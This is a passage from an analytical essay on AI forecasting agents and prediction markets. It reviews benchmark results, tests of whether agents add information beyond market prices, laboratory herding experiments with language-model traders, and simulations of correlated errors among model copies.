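| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions | Difference from copying the price |
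|---|---|---|
| Murphy's system | 83.8 | +2.3 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | +0.6 |
| Copying the price | 81.5 | 0 |
| Foresight-32B | 81.0 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5, without search | 80.4 | −1.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.5 | −1.9 |

Grok and Foresight each answered only one of the two rounds, so the last column compares them with the market price on only the questions they answered. None of the differences is statistically significant, but with 200 questions a real gain of two points could easily go undetected, so the result doesn't show that the best system added nothing. On the dataset questions, which have no market price, Murphy's system beat a baseline of historical frequencies by 4.5 points, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

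Even if the 2.3-point gain is real, some of it may not come from information the market lacked. The frozen price can be stale. In the October round, the share-price questions carried values from 16 October, ten days before forecasts were due. If the market prices were equally old, an agent could gain by reading ten days of news that traders had already absorbed. On Polymarket and Manifold questions it could also look up a newer price, because Murphy's agent had a tool for fetching price history up to the forecast date. Murphy also recalibrated the system's answers using the outcomes of other questions in the set, whereas the baseline used the unadjusted price. Recalibration can correct a general bias, such as a tendency to overprice unlikely events, without any knowledge of the particular event.

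Another of Murphy's experiments is relevant to double counting. The agent started from the market price, or from 50% if there was none, and updated by Bayes' rule. A language model judged how typical each batch of search results would be if the answer were Yes and if it were No. The program multiplied the logarithm of the ratio of these two judgements by a constant α and added the result to the log-odds. With independent pieces of evidence and sound judgements, α should be 1. On 80 questions, the best value ranged from 0 to 0.35 across the versions Murphy tried, so the evidence should have been given at most about a third of its apparent weight.

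One likely cause is that articles repeat each other and the price may already reflect them. Another is that the model made poor judgements, and the experiment can't separate the two. The best of these versions scored 65.7, compared with 63.1 for the starting probabilities alone and 70.4 when the model revised its estimate informally. Agents may therefore handle overlapping evidence better by judgement than by a formula that treats every article as new information.

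### What happens without the price

Alur and colleagues ran their forecaster with and without search, and with and without the market price, on 76 ForecastBench market questions. These are its Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Price withheld | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Seeing the price improved the model without search, but copying the price would have improved it more. Alur and colleagues note that the best overall system from ForecastBench's original study also did worse than the price, scoring 0.109 on these questions with the price in its prompt. With search, their own forecaster beat the price even without seeing it, but 76 questions are too few to be conclusive.

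They warn that access to prices can hide differences in forecasting skill. A weak system can get a respectable score by relying on the market price. In their own table, however, the benefit of search is nearly the same with the price withheld (0.031) as with it shown (0.028).

Murphy also ran systems without the market price. A system using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 70.2 on the overall index without the price and 72.0 with it. The index averages the scores on the market and dataset halves, and only the market half has prices, so the price raised the market score by about 3.6 points.

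In August 2025, Alur and colleagues tested how far AI forecasts were from market prices when the system wasn't given those prices. They collected forecasts on 1,750 questions from open markets, withholding the price and blocking the main prediction-market sites. The mean squared gap between forecast and price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without, or typical distances of 23 and 30 percentage points. They took the smaller gap as a sign of better forecasting, because market prices are usually good. That is reasonable when the system hasn't been given the price, but if the price were in the prompt, the system could reduce the gap by copying it.

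Without market prices or search, language models forecast only slightly better than the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, which Li and colleagues count as new to Claude, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 for always answering with the overall frequency of Yes. Three of the four models have later listed training cutoffs, but the fourth, Opus 4.1, scored 0.183, so the small lead doesn't seem to depend on remembered outcomes.

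*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) mainly examines contamination, which occurs when models remember the outcomes they are asked to forecast. Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 Manifold questions, again without prices or search. On the main set of 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher (worse) than that of ten large cloud models. On 94 questions that settled after every model's training cutoff, the gap was only 8.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right side on 70% of the questions settled before its cutoff and 44% of those settled after it. The average forecast of all 15 models on the 94 questions had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 0.50.

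On the 208 questions, Manifold's closing prices had a Brier score of 0.098, much better than the models' average of 0.266. Closing prices benefit from late news, so Douven also compared each model with the market prices at its training cutoff. Every model's Brier score was still at least 1.6 times that of the prices at its cutoff. For questions settled before the cutoff, this comparison used the closing price, but the model might have read the result during training.

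Contamination can also make a forecaster seem better informed than the market, because a model that has memorized the outcome will depart from the old price in the right direction. Search can leak outcomes too. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they replaced the forecast with 0.50 on every question with five or more suspected leaks, the overall Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leakage probably explains little of their forecaster's performance.

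Different models' errors are correlated even when the models don't see the market price. Li and colleagues found that the average correlation between models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions settled by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those settled on or after 30 June 2025. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome gives every sensible forecaster a bad score. But the rise was concentrated among the Claude models, which tended to give the same cautious answers to new questions.

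### How to test for added information

Accuracy scores can't be used to tell whether a model copied the market price, because a copied forecast is as accurate as the price. Alur and colleagues report that in ForecastBench's original study, the best model on the market questions scored 0.096, the same as the price. That model may have copied the price or made different forecasts that happened to score equally well.

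An agent that forecasts less accurately than the market price can still be more useful than one that copies it, because averaging its forecast with the price can reduce the error. Suppose the price typically misses the true probability by 10 percentage points, and an agent working from its own sources misses it by 15, with unrelated errors. The best weighted average gives the agent a weight of 0.31 and misses by 8.3 points, whereas averaging the price with a copy of itself leaves the error at 10. In general, an unbiased agent's forecast can improve on the price in this way if the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the price's typical error to the agent's, which is 10/15, or 0.67, in this example.

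Nobody observes true probabilities, so the practical test uses outcomes. For each question, let m be the market price, f the agent's forecast and o the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Combine price and forecast as m + w(f − m). The weight that gives the lowest mean Brier score is

w = Σ(o − m)(f − m) / Σ(f − m)²,

and the resulting improvement over the price alone is w² times the mean of (f − m)². The agent must therefore depart from the price, and its departures must tend towards the outcome. A copier never departs from it and adds nothing. Because w will fit some of the luck in any sample, the combination should face questions that played no part in choosing w.

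Alur and colleagues applied a version of this test to MarketLiquid, a set of 1,610 questions they built from 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology. Their forecaster scored 0.126, worse than the price at 0.111, but a combination of the two scored 0.106. The best weight on the forecaster was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. Given these figures, the formula implies that the forecasts typically lay about 21 points from the price, so the forecaster was not copying it. Each market supplied five questions with the same outcome, which makes the evidence weaker than 1,610 independent questions would provide. Still, the result is good evidence that an AI forecast can contain information missing from the price in an active market.

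Their result on the 76 ForecastBench questions is harder to interpret. The best weight on the forecaster was 0.87, and they concluded that the price added nothing to its forecasts. But the forecasts they tested had a Brier score of 0.075, which matches the run with the price in the prompt. If those forecasts came from that run, the price had already influenced them, so a low weight on adding it again is unsurprising. Showing the forecaster the price improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075, which suggests that the market did help.

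A fair test also needs the price from the moment the agent made its forecast. If the price is older, public news that came out in between will look like private information. Analysts should recalibrate the price before using it as the baseline, or an agent will pass just by assigning every long shot a lower probability than the market does. They should compare a second agent with the price and the first agent together, because ten copies of one model could each pass the test alone while adding much the same information.

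Douven's results support judging agents by what they add to a combined forecast. A statistical model trained to combine the 15 models' forecasts tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors differed more from the others' (rank correlation 0.48). Weight size had almost no relation to individual accuracy (−0.08). These correlations are rough because there were only 15 models, but they agree with the theory.

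### Measuring how far a forecast follows the price

How strongly an agent follows the price determines how fast it would correct an error. A direct way to measure this is to change the displayed price and keep everything else the same. The test for added information doesn't measure it. Neither does running the agent with and without the price, as Murphy and Alur and colleagues did, because a better score with the price may reflect sensible learning from an accurate price.

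For example, suppose an agent forecasts 28% when the prompt gives the market price as 30%, and 44% when it gives the price as 50%. The forecast rises 16 points when the price rises 20, so the weight on the price is 0.8. The experimenter would need to repeat each run several times, because an agent's forecasts vary even with identical prompts. The experimenter would also need to keep the real price out of the search results.

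How much weight a forecast should give the market price depends on the trading that produced that price. The experimenter should therefore also test whether agents give the price less weight when the prompt says it comes from one small purchase in an otherwise empty market. Agents that trust such a price as much as one from a busy market would spread an error that costs very little to create.

### Why replayed markets cannot show feedback

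Trading benchmarks seem closer to the real problem because the agent buys and sells. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays recorded order books and trades from four sets of Kalshi markets, on Bitcoin's price, New York's temperature and two American football competitions. Every five minutes, the agent sees the current prices and may place orders, which a simulator fills according to the recorded orders and trades, with fees. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, lost $110.62 of the $4,000 it started with across the four sets, while an agent trading at random lost $5.13. A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average made $66.68.

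This is a useful way to test whether a strategy is still profitable after fees. But all later prices come from a history in which the agent never traded, so even if it buys every contract at the best offer, the next recorded update doesn't reflect the purchase. There are also no traders following the agent or blogs quoting the odds it created. An agent prone to double counting its own influence would therefore have no chance to do so, and the flaw wouldn't show up in its results.

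Replays also overstate how much many agents could earn from the same strategy. The averaging rule made nearly all its profit in the Bitcoin markets, by buying after falls and selling after rises. If a thousand agents had followed it in the live market, their orders would have reduced those swings and eliminated most of the profit. In a replay, each agent could still earn as much as one trading alone. The error is slight for one small trader in a busy market, but it grows with the number of agents acting on the same signal.

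Arora and Malpani acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't model strategic interaction between agents, and they contrast it with simulators in which prices respond to trades. ForecastBench has the same limitation because its organisers freeze the price before any system submits a forecast. Both kinds of benchmark can measure how a price affects an agent, but measuring the agent's effect on the price requires a real-money or laboratory market where prices respond to trades.

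## Laboratory experiments: do AI agents follow the price or their own information?

In a laboratory market, the experimenter chooses what each agent knows and can therefore calculate how much the agent should learn from the price. Hansen and Lee, and separately Galanis, have run such markets with language models. Their agents usually traded on their own information and gave too little weight to what other traders' actions revealed.

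### A repeat of an experiment on finance professionals

Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009. The original participants were 32 employees of financial institutions in London, in four groups of eight. They traded an asset worth either 0 or 100 lire, a made-up currency, with equal chances. Each participant had a private signal, white or blue, which was white 70% of the time if the asset was worth 100 and blue 70% of the time if it was worth 0.

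In every round, each participant decided whether to buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing if their signal turned out to be white, and made a separate decision in case it was blue. A computer then picked one participant, showed them their signal and carried out the matching decision. Everyone saw the trade and the new price. Each participant was picked once over the eight rounds.

Asking for both decisions shows whether the signal affects the trader's choice. Hansen and Lee call it a rational decision when a trader would buy on white and sell on blue. A trader who would make the same trade on either colour has entered an information cascade. Hansen and Lee count that trade as herding if it follows the majority of earlier trades, and as contrarian if it goes against them. The word "rational" is a little misleading, because ignoring the signal can be more profitable in one version of the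 experiment.

A computerised market maker sets the price at the expected value of the asset, given the trades so far. In the version where news is certain, it prices trades as if every trader has a signal, so one purchase raises the price from 50 to 70 and a second raises it to 84. Following the signal is then always the best policy, as in Avery and Zemsky's model.

In the version with uncertain news, the market maker assumes only a 15% chance that news has changed the asset's value from 50. It therefore treats about 86% of trades as random, and the first purchase raises the price only to 54. But a trader who receives a signal knows there has been news and that most of the earlier trades came from informed people. After a few purchases, such a trader should value the asset above its price even with a blue signal, and can expect to profit by following the others.

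Hansen and Lee gave these instructions to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon. All four date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now old. In each session, one model played all eight traders, and each trader's prompt listed the earlier trades and that trader's own past decisions and reasons.

| Decision | People, certain news | AI, certain news | People, uncertain news | AI, uncertain news |
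|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white, sell on blue ("rational") | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade on either signal (cascade) | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Do nothing on either signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
| Sell on white, buy on blue (error) | 3% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The AI agents never herded in these runs, and all their cascade trades were contrarian. The professionals did herd, though less than readers might infer from the table. Cipriani and Guarino's published figures don't allow an exact split between herding and contrarian trades, so Hansen and Lee estimated one by simulation. They estimated that when news was certain, about 5% of the professionals' decisions were herding and 9% were contrarian trades.

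The models behind these averages also differed widely. With certain news, Llama 3 made a rational decision 98% of the time and Claude 3.7 71%, but Nova Pro did so 38% of the time and Claude 3.5 37%, both below the human figure. The sample is also small. Each model made 256 decisions in each version, but in only four sessions, and all four models faced the same asset values and signals.

### One simple rule explains most of the decisions

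Suppose an agent values the asset at 70 lire if its signal is white and 30 if it is blue, regardless of what other traders have done. These values are correct for the first trader, who has no earlier trades to learn from, but for later traders they leave out the information revealed by earlier trades.

With uncertain news, an agent that uses this rule looks almost perfectly rational. Each trade moves the price by about four points, and purchases must outnumber sales by six before the price passes 70. The price therefore nearly always stays between 30 and 70, where the agent buys on white and sells on blue.

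When news is certain, the same agent soon makes mistakes. One purchase raises the price to 70, which equals the agent's estimate on a white signal, so it sees no reason to buy. After a second purchase the price is 84, and the agent would sell on either signal. Most of the rise in rational decisions from 61% to 97% could come from the price moving less in the second version, so the rise is poor evidence that the models understood that version better.

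The agents' explanations support this reading. Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify them, and in about 63% the agent worked out the asset's value from the signal alone. With uncertain news, the share was 99% for both Claude models and 66% for Nova Pro, but only 4% for Llama 3, whose explanations more often referred to earlier trades. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision, but here the explanations match the trades.

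In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 lire, and two agents chose to buy whichever signal they received. One of them explained that even a blue (bad) signal left an expected value of 30, well above the price. But the price was low because other traders had already received bad signals. With one more, the asset was worth about 7, so buying on a blue signal would lose about 8 lire on average.

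If all the agents used the rule, and did nothing when the price equalled their estimate, the price could never go below 30 or above 70. Eight white signals in a row would justify a price of 99.9, but the market would reach 70 after the first one and stay there.

With uncertain news, the agents missed profits as well. Following the majority would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions, but they never did it. In one case Hansen and Lee describe, four purchases and one sale had brought the price to 62 lire. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, whereas the correct values were 96 and 83. After a blue signal, it would have sold an asset worth 83 lire for 62. The professionals were not much better. By the simulated estimate, they followed the majority profitably in about 4% of their decisions, although doing so would have been profitable in about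 40%.

Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed at 50 whatever the participants did. This is close to the adoption model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, where a cascade starts as soon as one choice leads the other by two. The models still followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, so the predicted cascades never began.

### Agents that follow when told to

A firm that uses AI to trade would probably train or instruct it to make the most profitable decision. To imitate this, Hansen and Lee had their software calculate when following the majority would be profitable and include this advice in the prompt. With uncertain news, the agents then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 lire. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded 75% of the time, while Nova Pro never did and tended not to trade when its signal conflicted with the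 advice.

These agents were taking advice, which is much easier than working out from a series of trades that herding would be profitable. But the result shows that one sentence in a prompt can remove the models' reluctance to herd.

The gain in payoff is probably overstated, because the formula behind the advice gives every earlier purchase the same weight as evidence. Suppose two agents buy because they have white signals, and a third buys because the prompt recommends it, bringing the price to 62. The third purchase reveals nothing about the asset, because that agent would have bought with either signal. A fourth agent with a blue signal should therefore still value the asset at 69, for an expected profit of 7 lire. The formula instead gives a value of 83 and an expected profit of 21 lire. It double-counts the first two signals, and the error grows with each agent that follows the advice.

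The models' caution also depended on how the experimenters labelled the signals. When green stood for good news and red for bad, the results hardly changed. Hansen and Lee then reversed the colours, so that red meant the asset was probably worth 100, and explained this in the prompt. With uncertain news, the average share of rational decisions fell from 99% to 51%. Claude 3.5 traded against its signal every time. Llama 3 made the same trade on either colour in half its decisions, and about 36% of its decisions were herding. One Llama agent chose to buy at a price of 99 on either signal, citing the rising price and the earlier purchases. Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro made no mistakes in this version, so the weakness may fade as models improve. Still, an agent that normally relies on its own information may start following others when that information is harder to interpret.

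Other changes produced at most a trace of herding. Hansen and Lee told agents that the lira was worthless, or that each lira was worth a million pounds. They also asked some agents to act like humans driven partly by greed and fear, and extended the sessions to 20 rounds.

### Three agents, three signals

In the experiment on finance professionals, a computer turned each trade into a price by a fixed rule. In Galanis's experiment, the agents set the price themselves by trading with an automated market maker that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Each agent has to infer what earlier traders knew from the current price, and the next agent makes inferences from the price after that agent's trade.

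In each market, three agents take turns trading in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. They trade on whether a company's quarterly profits will exceed one million. The answer depends on three signals, one for sales in each of three countries, and each signal is equally likely to be Yes or No. Every agent knows the rule that connects the signals to the answer, and knows which signals the others have received but not whether those signals are Yes or No. Galanis used four versions of increasing difficulty. In the first three, each agent has one signal. In the hardest, each agent has the other two agents' signals but not its own.

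| Version | Contract pays if | Price if agents ignore each other | Price with correct inference | Median final probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are Yes (all are) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 1, 1 | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three are Yes (the third is No) | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | almost 1 |
| Hard | all three are Yes (all are) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
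| Hardest | exactly two are Yes (all are) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

The two middle columns show the price after each agent's first turn. The contract is separable in all four versions, so by Ostrovsky's theorem fully rational traders would end up at the right answer.

In an example of the hard version, the market opens at 0.50 and the first agent's signal is Yes. The other two signals are each Yes with probability one half, so the agent values the contract at 0.25. It buys 110 No shares for £69.31, which lowers the price of Yes to 0.25. It expects a profit of £13.08.

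The second agent also has a Yes signal, and without looking at the price it would also estimate 0.25. But if the first agent's signal had been No, the contract would have been certain to fail, and the first agent would have pushed the price towards 0. The second agent can therefore infer from the price of 0.25 that the first signal is Yes. Knowing two signals, it raises its estimate to 0.50 and buys Yes shares until the price reaches that level. The third agent applies the same reasoning to the move from 0.25 to 0.50, concludes that all three signals are Yes, and buys until the price is almost 1.

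At settlement the second and third agents each gain £69.31, and the first loses £69.31 although it made no mistake. The first agent's trade moved the price away from the right answer but gave the others the information they needed, so judging the agent by this one result could be misleading.

Now suppose the agents ignore the information in the price. The first agent moves it to 0.25 as before. The second and third also estimate 0.25, find the price already there, and do nothing. The final price of 0.25 is further from the truth than the opening price of 0.50, even though each agent has assessed its own signal correctly.

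The hardest version requires a longer chain of reasoning. All three signals are Yes, so the contract fails, but each agent sees only the other two signals and can't tell whether its own is also Yes. The first agent leaves the price at 0.50, so the others can infer that the second and third signals aren't both No. The second agent leaves it at 0.50 too. The third must now work out what the second would have done if the third signal had been No. The second agent would have known that its own signal was Yes, that exactly two were Yes, and that the contract would pay, so it would have bought. It did not buy, so the third signal is Yes and the contract is worthless. This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see each other's hats but not their own. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle in a separate session, they described it fairly accurately, but none of them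 seems to have recognised it in the market.

### How often the markets found the answer

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small models run on a local computer. Most teams used three copies of one model, and the rest mixed models. The medians in the table above come from these markets.

The medians don't show how many markets ended close to the wrong answer. In the hard version, 26% ended within 0.1 of it, and in the hardest version 30% did. Some of this may come from bad trading by agents that reasoned well. One agent in an easy market correctly estimated a probability of 0.75, but then planned to buy 534 shares, which would take the price from 0.50 to 0.995, and described that price as still below its belief. The trade would have cost £465, with an expected loss of £65, whereas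 stopping at 0.75 would have earned an expected £13. It would also have misled the next agent, which would take a price of 0.995 as a sign of near certainty.

The prompt may have encouraged such trades. It listed how the price would change if the models bought certain fractions of the most they could afford, so that they wouldn't have to calculate this themselves. The planned purchase was half the maximum, but even a quarter would have taken the price to about 0.94.

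Comparing the medium and hard versions helps separate the ability to trade from the ability to infer. The rule and the first two agents' signals are the same in both. In the medium version, the third agent's signal is No, so it knows the answer without looking at the price. In the hard version, its signal is Yes, and it has to learn the rest from the other agents' trades. In January, 69% of medium markets ended within 0.1 of the right answer, compared with 44% of hard ones. Most of the third agents could evidently trade well on an answer they already knew, and having to infer it must account for a good part of the difference.

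More capable models did better, mainly by avoiding very large errors. Galanis rated the eight models using a public index of ability, on which they scored between 7 and 46 points. The mean logarithmic error fell by 0.22 for each extra point in a team's average score, but the median hardly changed. An agent's profit rose with its own score and fell as the average score in its market rose. Correct play would have earned an average of £25 per agent, but the agents lost an average of £46, and only Gemini 3 Flash made money.

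Galanis opened markets at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. These opening prices contained no information, but they would have influenced the final price if agents had deferred to them. The study found no average effect on accuracy, though it could easily have missed a moderate one. In the hardest version, however, the worst fifth of markets had larger errors when they opened closer to the truth. There is no obvious reason for this, and the effect on the average error in this version was only marginally significant, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

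### Why comments and advice did not help

In half the markets, the agents could post public comments. If each had posted its signals, even the hardest version would have been trivial. Yet comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the experiment was large enough to detect a change as small as 0.8 in the mean logarithmic error, which was about 5.

The competing agents were selective in their public comments, which averaged 40 words, compared with 84 for their private notes. Galanis used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or misstated it. Agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where the agent trading in round 6 still had another turn. The first two traders did not clearly become more open on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them. This looks more like a habit tied to the number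 of the round than a plan. An agent that reads other traders' posts therefore cannot rely on the content or the timing of a comment to tell what the writer knows.

Galanis then ran 1,728 more markets in which the prompt summarised results from the first wave, such as that the third trader tends to earn most and that public comments don't affect accuracy. Accuracy did not improve, but the agents became more guarded, and the gap in length between their private notes and public comments widened by about 15 words. The summary covered which markets had gone well but not how to infer a signal from a price, so it may have been the wrong advice.

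### Newer models

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the most capable models at the time, though stronger ones have appeared since. The first figure in each cell is the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the right answer, and the second is the share that ended within 0.1 of the wrong one.

| Version | January, all teams | January, four most capable teams | April, frontier models |
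|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% / 6% | 66% / 0% | 81% / 0% |
| Medium | 69% / 15% | 87% / 1% | 100% / 0% |
| Hard | 44% / 26% | 44% / 16% | 51% / 19% |
| Hardest | 19% / 30% | 22% / 9% | 17% / 10% |

The frontier models got every medium market right, so they had clearly learned to trade on an answer they knew. They got only half of the hard markets right. The 19% that ended near the wrong answer are more surprising, since no agent in those markets had any information against the contract. One possible cause is that the first agent's correct trade lowers the price, and a later agent that looks only at the direction of the move could take this as bad news. That would be a mistake, because a No signal would have sent the price to 0 instead of the level where it stopped.

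In the hardest version, two thirds of the frontier markets ended close to 0.50, compared with 38% in January. The price would stay near 0.50 if each agent used only the signals it could see. Newer models were confidently wrong less often in this version, but they were not right more often. Fewer confident errors help anyone reading the price, because 0.50 correctly indicates uncertainty. But the agents together had enough information to settle the question, and the price reflected none of it.

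### Learning too little and learning too much

In the hard market, agents that ignore the price leave it at 0.25. Agents that trust the price completely do the same, because after the first trade they accept it and see no reason to act. The trades are identical and two of the three signals are lost in both cases, so an outside observer couldn't tell which mistake the agents had made.

Compromising between the second agent's own estimate and the price doesn't help, because both are 0.25 and so is any weighted average of them, while the right answer is 0.50. The deference model works when everyone has a rough estimate of the same quantity, but agents who each have only part of the information needed must work out what each trader would have had to know to leave the price where it is.

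The harm from ignoring the price depends on why the price moved. In the experiment on finance professionals, an agent that always values the asset at 70 or 30, depending on its signal, will sell at 84 either way. The sale helps correct the price if a trader with no information pushed it up to 84, but removes some of the information in the price if two traders with good signals did. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of such agents could mean fewer bubbles, though they call this speculative. It would follow if herding were the main source of pricing errors. In a prediction market whose traders hold different information, agents that ignore the price could make it less accurate without any bubble forming.

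Human traders have similar trouble. Galanis cites a study by Page and Siemroth of 664 laboratory markets with human traders, in which prices contained nearly all the public information but less than half of the private information. Other experiments suggest that most people can manage about two steps of reasoning about what others know, which is roughly where the AI agents began to fail. The comparison is loose because no humans traded in Galanis's markets.

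The laboratory experiments also don't show that AI agents in live markets ignore prices. The prompts stated how accurate each agent's signal was, which encouraged a quick calculation. An agent in a live market has search results of unknown quality and a price that is a single clear number with a reputation for being right, so it may well rely more on the price. The altered-price test proposed for forecasting agents would measure how much the price influences them.

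### What neither design tests

In both experiments, each agent's signal carried information of its own, and the agents knew this, so they did not have to work out whether two trades came from two discoveries or from one news story that both traders had read. The designs therefore exclude the kind of double counting in the five-buyer example. An agent that learned to draw strong conclusions from other agents' trades would do better in these experiments, but it could do worse in a market where most traders had read the same article.

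In Galanis's markets, only the three traders could comment. There were also no outsiders quoting the price or repeating posts, so an agent's influence could not return to it through their reports. The signals fixed the outcome before trading began, so trading could not affect it.

No agent had real money at stake, and no agent's money carried over beyond the session. Hansen and Lee's agents behaved much the same whether the lira was worthless or worth a fortune, so promising larger payoffs in a prompt is no substitute for real stakes. Neither experiment ran long enough for losses to weaken the agents that misread prices, and Galanis gave every agent a fresh £1,000 in each market.

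Giving agents separate signals also doesn't stop them from all making the same mistake about the price. In one session of the experiment on finance professionals, the price was 30, and every agent running on Claude 3.5 decided not to trade if its signal was blue. Hansen and Lee quote one agent that saw no advantage in trading because its own estimate of the asset's value was also 30. An estimate that counted the earlier sales would have been about 16, so every agent should have decided to sell on a blue signal.

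## Simulated markets: shared errors and shared false information

In the laboratory experiments, each agent received its own information. Agents in a live market may have much less new information to share with each other, because many of them run on the same few models and read the same news. Two simulations from 2026 examine such agents. In one, copies of a single model trade with the same misconceptions. In the other, every trader reads the same false commentary about a stock.

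### Ten copies of one model

Begin and colleagues ran an LMSR market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded with each other. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each offered one correct and one incorrect answer. The agents traded in random order for three rounds per question. Each agent started with $100 and carried its gains and losses from one question to the next, for 50 questions.

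Each agent received a prompt with the question and the current prices, and gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Most agents reported a confidence above 0.9, whether or not they were right. To compare their mistakes, Begin and colleagues scored each answer 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and correlated these scores between agents. The average correlation was 0.70, so ten agents counted as about 1.4 independent ones. As the number of agents rose from 5 to 40, the equivalent number of independent agents stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and accuracy between 66.0% and 69.6%.

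The ten-agent market gained nothing from its size. It scored 67.6%, and two other runs with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%, while a single agent working alone scored 70.2%. If ten agents were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 90% of the time. The lack of any gain is better evidence than the shortfall of 2.6 points that Begin and colleagues stress, because the market's score is uncertain by 5.2 points either way.

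The agents' errors seem to be correlated mostly because copies of the same model make the same mistakes on their own. Copying one another through the price, which the agents could see, seems to explain little of the correlation. When copies of the same model answered separately, outside any market, their errors had a correlation of 0.59 in one set of runs and 0.65 in another. In two sets of markets with ten honest agents, the correlation was 0.60 and 0.66.

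The trading rule also gave the agents no reason to learn from the price. Each agent stakes a share of its wealth equal to the gap between its confidence and the price. Suppose three agents with $100 each favour answer A with 95% confidence. Trading in turn, they spend $45, $27 and $19, and raise A's price from 0.50 to 0.80. A fourth agent with $100 is equally confident in B, which now costs 0.20, so it spends $75 and brings A down to 0.38. A trader who learned from prices would treat 0.80 as a sign that others had reasons to prefer A. Under this rule, an agent instead bets more when the price of its preferred answer is lower, so one dissenter can outweigh three others. Some of the market's disappointing accuracy may therefore come from the rule rather than from correlated errors.

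Shared mistakes may also explain an odd result with saboteurs. In one set of markets, eight of the ten agents were told to identify the true answer and bet against it, and accuracy was 55.2%. When the software cancelled saboteurs' bets if the price of the true answer was above 0.65, accuracy rose to 77.2%, higher than in the honest markets. Begin and colleagues interpret this as deterrence, because the LMSR makes it expensive to overturn a confident price. But when the honest agents favour a wrong answer, the saboteurs probably believe it too, so their bets against it push the price towards the truth. The rule lets those helpful bets through and cancels many of the harmful ones. No real trader could follow it, since it depends on knowing the right answer.

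### Before and after preference training

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, preference training, they show it pairs of answers and make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Begin and colleagues suspected that preference training makes copies of a model agree, and tested this on checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training.

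Their main comparison uses Tulu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, immediately before and after direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from them. A lone agent that always answers with full confidence and is wrong a fraction e of the time has a Brier score of e. If a very large group of copies votes, and we treat the share of votes for an answer as its probability, the expected Brier score is e² + ρe(1 − e).

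| Tulu 3 model | Error correlation (ρ) | Right answers | Brier score, one agent | Brier score, vote share of a large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 0.56 | 64.4% | 0.356 | 0.255 |
| 8B, after | 0.80 | 66.7% | 0.333 | 0.288 |
| 70B, before | 0.47 | 67.9% | 0.321 | 0.204 |
| 70B, after | 0.75 | 78.1% | 0.219 | 0.176 |

In both the 8B and 70B models, preference training removed more than half of the benefit of asking a group of copies. Before preference training, copies tended to disagree when the model was unsure, so an observer could tell from the disagreement not to trust the answer. Afterwards they agreed more often, including when they were wrong. This made the 8B group's forecasts worse. The 70B group's forecasts improved despite more correlated errors, because the model itself became much more accurate.

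The checkpoints in each pair differ only by the preference stage, so the comparison is good evidence that this stage raised the correlation. In a third pair, from Princeton, the correlation rose even more, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier checkpoint was right only 54% of the time. A model that is close to guessing makes scattered errors, which keeps the correlation low.

Preference training is unlikely to be the only cause, since a Llama model with no fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.36. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed another open model family, Olmo 3, through its training and measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the version that reasons step by step, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the original diversity and preference training only 4%. In the version that answers directly,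 the losses were 38% and 23%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the training data. Varied answers are not the same as independent errors, but the result suggests that the stage at which copies become alike depends on how the developer trained the model.

### Mixing temperatures, roles and models

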